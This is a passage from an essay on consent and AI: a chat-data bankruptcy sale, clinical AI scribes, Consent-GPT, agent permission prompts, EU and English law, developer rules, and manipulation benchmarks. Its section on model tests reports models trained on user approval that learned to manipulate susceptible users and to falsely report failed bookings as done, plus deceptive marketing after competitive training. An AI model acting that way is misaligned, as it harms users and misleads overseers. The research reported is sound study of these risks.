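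In November, Character.AI chose a first bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed one day earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the contract required a court order allowing chats and account data to be transferred without further consent, and that the seller's privacy promises would lapse once the sale closed. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. The chats included sexual exchanges and talk of self-harm, and came with users' internet addresses and the risk scores the company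 had assigned to people it had flagged. *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

The terms have changed since then. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. It denies selling to a data buyer, and says adults' information moves with the platform so that they can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the deal around the end of the month.

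The company has a point about people who want to continue their conversations. A two-year conversation with a character can continue only if the new operator has the record of it, so for them the transfer is part of the service, as surgery was part of the help that the Haitian patients agreed to. The argument doesn't apply to someone who left the app in 2024, or to uses that the service can do without, such as reselling the chats or training unrelated models on them. The court could approve the transfer and still forbid those uses.

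Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale*, notes that adults who dislike the deal can ask for a copy of their data and delete their accounts. A copy preserves the words but not the character, since the AI models go to the buyer, and requesting one doesn't stop the original data from going there too. Deleting the account before the sale should keep the chats out of it, but it also ends the relationship.

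Minors have no such choice. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had already stopped them from having open-ended conversations in 2025. Excluding their accounts from the sale protects their privacy, but a child who registered with a false age may still count as an adult.

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Smalley that customers should at the very least have to opt in. A user's silence is weak evidence of permission, because many users won't have heard about the sale. But if the company enforced an opt-in rule by deleting the records of everyone who didn't reply, a user who missed one email might come back to find her companion gone. The buyer could instead keep those users' accounts sealed until they log in and decide.

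Without something of that kind, the number of deleted accounts will be the only visible measure of refusal. A low number would be easy to misread, because the people who kept their accounts would include some who are happy with the buyer, some who never heard of the sale, and some who hate it but can't face losing the character they talk to every night.

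## Studies of consent procedures that involve AI

Keeping an account open is weak evidence of what its owner agreed to. Some researchers have studied what happens when people are asked directly to let an AI record them or learn from them, to agree to an operation that an AI has explained, or to approve an AI agent's next action. These studies come closest to measuring consent itself, though most measure how well informed people are and assume they could have refused.

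### An AI in the consulting room

Many clinics now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients of a New York hospital system who had already encountered such software. It also draws on observations of and interviews with 18 doctors who were trying the software. Given a brief description of the software, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

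Almost a third of the original consents were lost after the more detailed request, which suggests that the brief description left out facts that mattered to people. For example, 59.2% of the patients didn't want the software's vendor to have their data. But nobody tested the extra facts one at a time, so it is unclear which put people off. A second, more detailed request may also sound like a warning. One doctor reported that patients sometimes become suspicious simply because someone asks.

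Refusing had no consequences for patients in the survey, which seems to have presented the choice as hypothetical. Refusing can be harder in a real appointment. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one doctor asked. A patient wondered whether opting out was possible, or whether the practice would just work this way from now on. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a large rollout at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after staff explained the software or put up a sign. These patients and those in the survey differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but ignoring a sign is much easier than objecting to it.

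In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 people, about a third thought they would be more likely to consent if their clinician recommended the software, and 11% thought they would be less likely. People may underestimate a clinician's influence, since it is hard to imagine in advance how awkward refusing would feel.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients about the software before the visit and asking for consent again in the room. They also suggest letting patients accept it for routine visits but refuse it for mental health assessments. This could improve care as well as consent, because patients who are afraid to refuse the recording can still withhold information, and 35% of the patients expected to censor themselves about mental health if the software was listening.

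### Agreeing to train an AI

Other experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, some players learned that their choices would train an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI held out for fair splits more often, even when this cost them money.

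In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let players choose whether their data would train an AI. Most opted in, and most skipped the information about how the training would work. People who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training. Only those who read it rejected more unfair offers. People spent about as much time reading a long explanation as a short one, and changed their behaviour about as much.

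When someone says yes and then behaves as if nobody had asked, the yes is weak evidence of informed consent. However, the readers chose to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness. The stakes were also tiny. People need to understand far less to permit learning from a few moves in a game than from a year of their private conversations.

Sometimes the person concerned doesn't make the choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studies the signals websites use to opt out of AI training and traces about three quarters of the opt-outs on its Czech and Slovak lists to one platform's default setting. It calls this delegated consent. Many of the site owners might well have refused AI training if asked, but a count of opt-outs can't show how many.

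### Operations explained by a chatbot

AI may be more useful for explaining other things that people consent to. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, including a few randomised trials. In a trial on coronary angiography, a heart examination, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks better than those who went through the usual process with a doctor, but were no more satisfied. In another, men who used GPT-4 before a vasectomy consultation needed 7.7 minutes with the doctor instead of 10.6. The doctors also had the impression, not based on a test, that these men understood the procedure better.

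In a third trial, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied after a consent process that included ChatGPT. Lower anxiety is welcome but doesn't by itself show better consent, since the sedative in Dougherty's example also made the patient worry less. Reassurance counts in a chatbot's favour only if patients know the risks at least as well as they would have without it.

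Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied errors during real consultations before hip replacements in Berlin. The first 12 patients asked a doctor their questions, the next 12 asked ChatGPT, and the last 12 asked a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's documents. In the two AI groups, a doctor typed in each question and read the answer aloud.

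| | Doctor only | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with hospital documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked by 12 patients | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Answers with false or misleading content | not assessed | 38% | 10% |
| Average length of an answer | not assessed | 283 words | 91 words |

One answer placed the X-ray for a dislocated hip after the joint had been put back, although doctors need it beforehand to rule out a fracture. Doctors corrected the errors at the end of each session. More than a third of the unaided ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Before the corrections, patients who had heard those answers were still about as satisfied with how informed they were as they had been before hearing them. Satisfaction is therefore a poor check on an explanation's accuracy.

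The extra questions are encouraging, since people may feel freer to ask a machine questions when there is no rush. But the groups were small and the researchers didn't assign patients to them at random. Patients in all three groups still preferred a human doctor with worse information to an AI alone with better information. The study used a 2024 model, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

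Consent forms are a simpler job for AI, because a doctor can check the text before any patient sees it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, reports that GPT-4 lowered the typical reading level of forms used at 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9 (university level) to 8.9. AI editing also made forms for liver surgery in Korea easier to read, but reviewers gave their descriptions of risk lower marks. None of the studies of simplified forms in the review showed that patients understood more or made better decisions.

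### The Consent-GPT debate

The proposal by Allen and colleagues goes further, since a chatbot would take over much of the consent conversation. The case for it rests partly on how poor that conversation can be now. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 550 British surgeons in which nearly half finished consent discussions within ten minutes. Hospitals also commonly ask for consent on the morning of the operation. A patient who can question a chatbot at home for two weeks has more time to think, and probably finds it easier to back out than one who is already in hospital for the operation.

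One objection is that a chatbot can make things up. Another is that it can't take responsibility for what it tells a patient, which on many philosophical accounts means it can't itself take consent. The 2025 paper therefore assumes that the chatbot only informs patients and records the conversation, while clinicians still judge whether the patient has capacity and is deciding freely. That division of labour seems sensible, but a surgeon who reads a tidy transcript just before operating may miss hesitation that someone in the room would have seen, and busy clinicians may come to rely on the transcript too much.

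Allen and colleagues surveyed 376 British adults, who all read the same transcript of a consent conversation about gallbladder surgery. Some believed that the patient was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor and some to Consent-GPT.

| Who held the conversation | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would have been satisfied as the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 98% | 97% |
| Junior doctor | 96% | 93% |
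| Consent-GPT | 88% | 60% |

Most people accepted the AI-assisted consent as valid, including many who would have disliked the process. They were also somewhat more likely to think the patient could justifiably sue if something went wrong than when a human had handled the consent. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, but the difference should, if anything, have helped the chatbot, because Consent-GPT was available for two weeks while the human conversations lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery.

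These are onlookers' judgements about validity, which can be wrong. The patient in the story also wanted the operation from the start, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept a chatbot's role if the patient had doubts, or whether the chatbot would have helped a doubtful patient say no.

### Can a persuasive explainer stay neutral?

No explanation is perfectly neutral, but an organisation that needs volunteers also has a reason to instruct a chatbot to encourage people to take part. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite hospitals' answers to common questions about clinical trials. They told it to write simple, empathetic answers of at most 50 words and to include "positive evidence" that would encourage participation.

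The new answers were much easier to read, at about grade 7 instead of grade 11, and more positive in tone. Among 440 Americans, attitudes to taking part improved by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale after people read the new answers and by 0.13 after they read the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. Intentions barely differed, with 16% of those who read the new answers and 18% of those who read the originals switching to yes.

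The effect on attitudes was larger among people who most feared unknown side effects, among Black participants and among those aged 65 or over, though the last group had only 21 people. Chuan and colleagues find this promising because trials recruit too few older and Black patients. The result is less reassuring as evidence about consent. Frightened people may have changed their attitudes because the answers dealt with their fears, or because the answers were cheerful and short. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the same rewriting made the text both simpler and more encouraging.

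AI can also encourage people when the aim is only to inform them. The review by Dababneh and colleagues includes a comparison of leaflets about four pain medicines, in which the AI's versions were more positive than the traditional ones. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey about AI summaries of consent forms for cancer trials, in which more than 80% of participants reported both better understanding and greater interest. That might be a good result, since people often become interested in things once they understand them.

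To test whether a chatbot informs patients or persuades them, researchers could ask patients what matters most to them, then have the chatbot explain one treatment that suits those priorities and another that doesn't. Agreement should rise for the suitable treatment and fall for the unsuitable one if the chatbot informs people well, but will probably rise for both if it mainly persuades. This is a better test than looking for equal numbers of yeses and noes, which wouldn't prove that the chatbot was neutral, because most people who need an appendix operation and understand what it does will want one.

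### Approving what an agent does

Researchers can't tell from the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts how carefully people read them. If 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count how many users approve.

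In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is that people stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Some of the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

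People do refuse when they have something they can judge. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the agent's goal, which the user is well placed to assess, while a single command may mean little even to a programmer. Plans probably also contain more to disagree with, so the 39% doesn't prove that users read them carefully. And a plan omits many of the later actions, so approving it doesn't clearly permit all of them.

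Near-automatic approval is weak evidence of consent. Permission covers an action as the person understood it, and someone who hasn't read the prompt has no particular action in mind. The click may still make the user responsible for the result, as a signature on an unread contract often does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automatic check replaced the prompts. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

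Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules about what it may run without asking, and many of these rules allow, for example, any Python program. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing any command. Such a rule gives broad but genuine permission only if the user knows that, rather than thinking it covers only a few small scripts. A user who does know has perhaps given the decision more thought than someone who clicks through 50 prompts.

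Since August 2026 the automatic check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, so it may well protect users better than their own review does. But it screens mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it could allow an action the user hasn't agreed to, such as rewriting a document the user wanted left alone.

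### What the designs leave out

Most of these studies varied what people heard or who told them, then measured understanding, satisfaction or agreement. None varied what people would lose by refusing. Chuan and colleagues came closest to checking whether an AI had made people want to agree, because they recorded attitudes and intentions before and after people read the answers. But they did not tell participants afterwards that the answers were meant to encourage them.

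A clinic could measure how hard it is for patients to refuse note-taking software, but it would need to randomise, in the same study, both how much patients learn about the software and whether they answer the doctor in person or fill in a form at home.

| Share who agree | Answer the doctor in person | Answer on a form at home |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 90% | 80% |
| Full description | 75% | 50% |

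If the full description lowered agreement by 15 percentage points in person and by 30 on the form, half of the effect of being informed would not show up in the consulting room, because some people who had learned enough to refuse still couldn't bring themselves to do so in person. A study that varied only the description would miss this. The clinic would also have to give patients who refused the same length of appointment and the same attention, and ask them afterwards whether they had expected this.

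Researchers could adapt the disclose-and-withdraw trial proposed earlier to test whether an AI made people want to agree, by comparing a neutral explainer with an encouraging one. They should also test whether people know the facts that would change their minds, which matters more than a general score for understanding.

Studies of AI agents would benefit from planting commands that are harmless but unwanted. For example, a participant could ask an agent to tidy a folder but leave the old drafts where they are, and the agent could then ask for permission to move them. Participants could catch this without security expertise if they paid attention to what they wanted. Researchers could also interrupt people just after they click to approve a command and ask what they approved.

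Hardly any of these studies follow people long enough to see what their agreement leads to. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent to AI training can undermine a person's later autonomy, because the resulting systems may restrict their options or shape their choices. Similarly, if nearly all patients accept a clinic's note-taking software, doctors may get out of the habit of typing, and managers may shorten appointments to match. A patient who changes her mind two years later would then need a kind of appointment the clinic no longer offers.

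## Legal tests and developers' rules

Courts and regulators have to decide cases while philosophers still disagree about what makes consent free. European privacy law focuses on what people lose by refusing consent. The EU's AI Act focuses on how a system influences people and how badly they are harmed. English courts have a doctrine for people who trusted the other side too much. AI developers also write rules for their own models, but a model can't be sued for breaking them.

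### Free consent to the use of data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company can also use personal data without consent on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the consent was free.

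The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) uses four criteria for free consent, all of which must be met. People must be able to refuse without detriment. There must be no clear imbalance of power between them and the company. The company shouldn't make a service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need. It must also let people accept one use of their data and refuse another.

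The opinion arose from a dispute about Meta. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users who refuse unnecessary data use must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting tracking for personalised advertising and paying €9.99 a month, or €12.99 on a phone. The EDPB concluded that, in most cases, large platforms will not get valid consent by offering only those two options. Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* notes that the opinion is non-binding. The opinion covers only large platforms and behavioural advertising.

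The EDPB's reasoning applies more widely. A user who neither pays nor consents loses the service, and the EDPB counts that as a detriment if the service matters to her daily life, her friendships or her search for work. The loss is greater if she has used the service for years, since she may have to leave behind contacts, messages and saved preferences. The EDPB is particularly wary of companies that attract people with a free service and introduce the choice between paying and consenting once they rely on it.

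The EDPB rejects the argument that unhappy users can go to a competitor, because people's freedom to refuse would then depend on what other companies offer. The alternative has to come from the same company and be no worse than the original, except for differences caused by the missing data. The EDPB also urges companies to add a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as ads on topics that users pick from a list.

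This standard is stricter than most of the philosophical ones. Losing Instagram is hardly the serious harm Colburn has in mind, so he would presumably count most of these users' consent as voluntary. The EDPB's position makes more sense on a moral baseline like Wertheimer's, because if people have a right to refuse tracking, charging them for refusing looks more like a threat than an offer. CCIA Europe, a trade association, objected to the position, warning of a "two-speed data protection regime" in which consent would mean one thing for large platforms and another for everyone else.

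The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to companies it has designated as gatekeepers. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for not offering a version that used less personal data but was otherwise equivalent. The fine covered the period from March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised advertising. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would change the choice again from January 2026, letting EU users either share all their data for fully personalised ads or share less data for less personalised ones.

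### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and the ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban has three conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

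The last condition excludes many cases. The persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop criticised the books that weren't sponsored. A regulator might well call that deceptive and accept that it changed people's decisions, but the harm to each shopper was only a slightly less suitable e-book. The same sales technique could easily be illegal if applied to someone's pension. It is less clear what happens when a system costs a million people €10 each, since the text covers significant harm to a group but gives no rule for adding up small losses.

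Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission excluded loneliness from this list because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits loneliness could still fall under the general ban on manipulative techniques. The Act's preamble allows ordinary lawful advertising and psychological treatment that follows the law and medical standards.

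The drafters took a middle course on intent. The ban applies where distortion is either the objective or the effect, and nobody has to intend the harm, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate. The Commission's guidelines also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training against its maker's wishes, for instance by learning to game the ratings people give it. This is close to the functional view of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed.

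### Trust and undue influence

The English doctrine of undue influence has long protected people who agreed to something because they trusted the wrong person. A court can set aside a gift or contract if one party obtained it by abusing influence over the other. The victim can try to prove the abuse directly, but often she can't because the other party exerted the influence in private over years, so courts also allow her to prove it indirectly.

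A person who challenges a transaction for undue influence can show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that ordinary motives don't readily account for the transaction. The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. The songwriter Gilbert O'Sullivan, for example, got out of agreements he had made as a young man with the manager he relied on. The law presumes trust in some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, but spouses, employers and employees have to prove it.

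The doctrine applies only to transactions that call for an explanation. A patient's Christmas present to her doctor doesn't need to be justified, but the transfer of her house does.

The usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence is to show that the person had independent advice. When a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, the bank can protect itself by having a solicitor explain the documents to her face to face, without her husband present. The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the deal. In the leading case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords recognised that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence, so advice is evidence of a free decision but doesn't guarantee one.

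The Victorian case of *Allcard v Skinner* closely resembles that of an AI companion that replaces everyone else in a person's life. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and gave her property to its superior. The rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without permission. The judges thought that she could have recovered what was left of her gifts if she had sued soon after leaving, but she waited about six years, and the majority held that this was too long.

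Nobody knows how far this would apply to AI. An assistant isn't a legal person, so a court would first have to decide whether trusting the assistant amounts to trusting the company that runs it. But the doctrine offers a sensible answer to a problem the philosophical accounts leave open. The woman's click and her satisfaction can't show whether she decided freely, so somebody has to examine how she came to agree. Shifting the burden gives that job to the firm, which has the conversations and knows what it trained the assistant to do.

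### The woman's agreement under each test

Suppose a court could apply all three tests to the woman who accepted a higher price and let the firm train on her conversations. The GDPR test would cover only the training permission, and only if the firm relies on consent for it. The firm may have little choice but to rely on consent if she talked about her health or sex life, since companies normally need explicit consent to use such information.

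| | Talked into it | Dependent on the assistant | No acceptable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Invalid if the firm misled or pressured her | Doubtful if refusing means losing the service | Probably invalid if refusing means losing the service |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Legal unless significant harm is likely | Probably outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Undue influence | She can have it set aside if she proves abuse | The firm may have to explain itself | Little help |

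She has the best chance of success if the assistant played on her loneliness. The EDPB requires consent to be free of inappropriate influence from the company, and an English court would only need to find that the undue influence was one factor in her decision. The AI Act probably wouldn't help her unless the deal harmed her far more than a higher monthly bill would.

The EDPB treats reliance and lock-in like hers as signs of an imbalance of power, but the firm could largely cure the problem by letting her refuse training on her conversations and keep the same service. In English law, open-ended permission to use a year of her confidences might call for an explanation, though a price rise of a few pounds wouldn't. An explanation is particularly likely to be needed if she had been asking the assistant about all her decisions, and the firm couldn't then count the assistant's own account of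 the terms as independent advice.

When her employer has left her no alternative, nobody has manipulated her or abused her trust, so only the GDPR could help her. The EDPB looks at whether people have a realistic alternative, and a company can't excuse itself by showing that someone else removed it. This is close to Olsaretti's view of voluntariness, and is probably the clearest case of regulators taking a side in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. But the GDPR protects only her data. None of the three tests would release her from the higher price, so for that she would have to look to her contract, consumer law or competition law.

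Remedies are also weak. She can withdraw her consent to data use at any time, but the firm can't easily remove what its model has already learned. A court that sets aside a contract tries to put both sides back where they were before it, and may order compensation if it can't. If she keeps renewing after the influence has ended, a court may decide that she has affirmed the contract.

### Laws on companion chatbots

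American states have started to regulate companion services directly. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a similar notice wherever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, along with a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from that user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

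Neither law does much to ensure informed consent. The woman already knows that her assistant is a machine, and she wouldn't learn from a reminder every three hours that it asks about her sister in the week before renewal. An early version of the California bill would have addressed the problem more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

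### What developers tell their models

Developers can set rules on matters the law doesn't cover, such as how warm a model should be or whether it should flatter. Three have published documents on how their models should behave.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to influence people in ways that "exploit psychological weaknesses" or bypass their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This rule of thumb resembles Colburn's test of whether a preference survives disclosure and has the same gaps.

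Anthropic wants Claude not to optimise for engagement, and to ask in effect whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. Someone who comes for emotional support should get it, along with help finding support elsewhere. This approach seems humane, but the test is unreliable for long-term users, because a year with the product may have shaped what they endorse.

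OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis and omitting relevant facts as steering. This rule fits the bookshop's sales methods better than a ban on guilt trips would, although on its face it doesn't cover a seller's agenda. In October 2025 OpenAI added a passage on real-world ties, which discourages the model from contributing to users' isolation or emotional reliance on it.

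Microsoft released its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The draft runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) mostly describes provisions about who controls the model. The model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. An agent working alone has an agreed stopping point and needs new authorisation to go past it. This limit would help when users approve more than they realise, because permission would run out instead of continuing by default.

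Microsoft's order of authority puts its own code first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, and then the user's preferences. Hennis concludes that this places the business's policies below Microsoft's code, but users' preferences rank lower still. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against them. It says no business can order Claude to create false urgency, make threats or exploit users' emotions. That protection could matter more to the woman than any general praise of autonomy, since it is the business that wants to keep her subscribed.

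These documents state aims, and they differ in how closely developers have tied them to training. Anthropic has written that the constitution "plays a crucial role" in training Claude, a line that Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, quotes critically in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). Microsoft wasn't using its draft in training when it published it, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hennis advises buyers to treat the draft as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control they can rely on.

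### How models behave in tests

Developers' own tests suggest that rules can change how models behave. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Its automated graders rated 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies as compliant with its rules, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and compliant replies don't show that users stay independent. Sharma and colleagues had to look at real conversations to find what Claude's users regretted.

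*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, offers an outside comparison. The team wrote 1,000 scenarios, mostly with the help of an AI, in which a user with a given personality and weak points asks for help with topics ranging from shopping and life planning to emotional support. One model plays the assistant and GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. The assistant gets its main objective from a separate instruction that the user can't see. Another copy of GPT-4o then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, such as false urgency, faked authority and fostering dependency, for a maximum total of 150.

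Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points: DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All four are among the more capable models in the set. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, and Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that better training can make a model capable without making it as manipulative. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common tactics, averaging above 3 points out of 10. The models never flatly denied facts in 13,000 conversations. Like the trials with human participants, the benchmark suggests that models mostly avoid the crude methods that would be easiest to ban.

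The scores shouldn't be read as the chance that a model manipulates its user. The judge also saw the assistant's private reasoning, so intentions the user never saw could raise a model's score. How much DeepSeek V3.2 manipulated also depended heavily on whether its hidden objective was malicious or benign, so the benchmark partly measures what models will do for whoever writes their instructions.

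Yue and colleagues also rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Resistance fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of −0.89, and emotional blackmail and dependency had the strongest links to giving in. But the user was GPT-4o playing a character with assigned weaknesses, and it may have given in because the role seemed to require it. The correlation uses only 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, so the pattern looks tidier than it would across individual conversations. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations, which helps check the AI judge's ratings but can't show how real users would react.

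Training can also teach a model to do what a developer's written rules forbid. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using simulated users' approval as the reward. In settings such as therapy and travel booking, the models learned to win approval by harmful means. One told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week, and booking assistants claimed that failed reservations had gone through.

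Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that spot-checks ordinary conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another AI to filter out bad conversations, sometimes helped but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

Those models were small, and GPT-4o-mini played the users. A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update, which made the mechanism look much less hypothetical, though flattering everyone differs from targeting susceptible users. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou then trained models to compete for simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Companies can reduce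 such effects, but according to a set of proposals from Georgetown Law, they are unlikely to do so unprompted because flattery may be good for revenue.

### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can take away help that people knowingly want. Someone with no one else to talk to may understand exactly what an AI companion is, enjoy it, and accept that giving it up would hurt. A reader commenting on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects on these grounds to an instruction telling Claude to be "especially careful" not to let users become attached or dependent. The reader argues that the instruction is a problem for users without other relationships, whatever its effect on the developer.

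Xu and colleagues make the fullest argument against uniform restriction. Companion systems have supported isolated people and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students with nobody to confide in. A rule that removes warmth for everyone would remove those benefits too. It may also fail to prevent the harm, which comes from a pattern that builds up over many conversations and can do so in neutral as well as affectionate language. People who lose a companion on a regulated service may turn to an unsupervised open-weight model rather than to other people, which would increase the total harm and make it harder to see. This last claim is plausible, but Xu and colleagues give no figures for how many people would move.

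Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effects depend on what its users would have done without it, a comparison that is easy to overlook. An evening with an assistant is a loss if it replaces dinner with friends, but may be a gain if it replaces brooding alone. A rule has to treat both cases the same unless somebody finds out which is which, and that requires looking closely at people's private lives.

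Protecting only vulnerable groups avoids some of this but is paternalistic in a different way. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for the old, the ill and the isolated might all apply, and a cautious system would pick the strictest, whatever this person wanted. A 40-year-old who has just lost a job fits no category and gets no protection. Labels can also stigmatise, and users learn what to leave out to avoid them. Xu and colleagues would instead have systems respond to signs in the conversation, such as growing exclusivity or a habit of handing over decisions. They make an exception for children, whose expectations of relationships may be changing in ways that don't show in what they type.

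English judges drew a related distinction in *Allcard v Skinner*, reasoning that the law protects people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly. Applied to AI, that suggests regulating what a company does with people's attachment rather than the attachment itself. Without making an AI companion any less friendly, a regulator could forbid it to plead with users who try to cancel, and could require the firm to keep serving people who refuse to let it train on their conversations.

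This doesn't remove every conflict. A fully informed user might say that she likes a companion that begs her to stay, and a ban on begging would override her. Letting her turn begging on herself would respect her choice, provided that the firm, rather than the companion, asked her early on. A firm that sincerely believes its users want begging shouldn't object to leaving the setting off until they turn it on.
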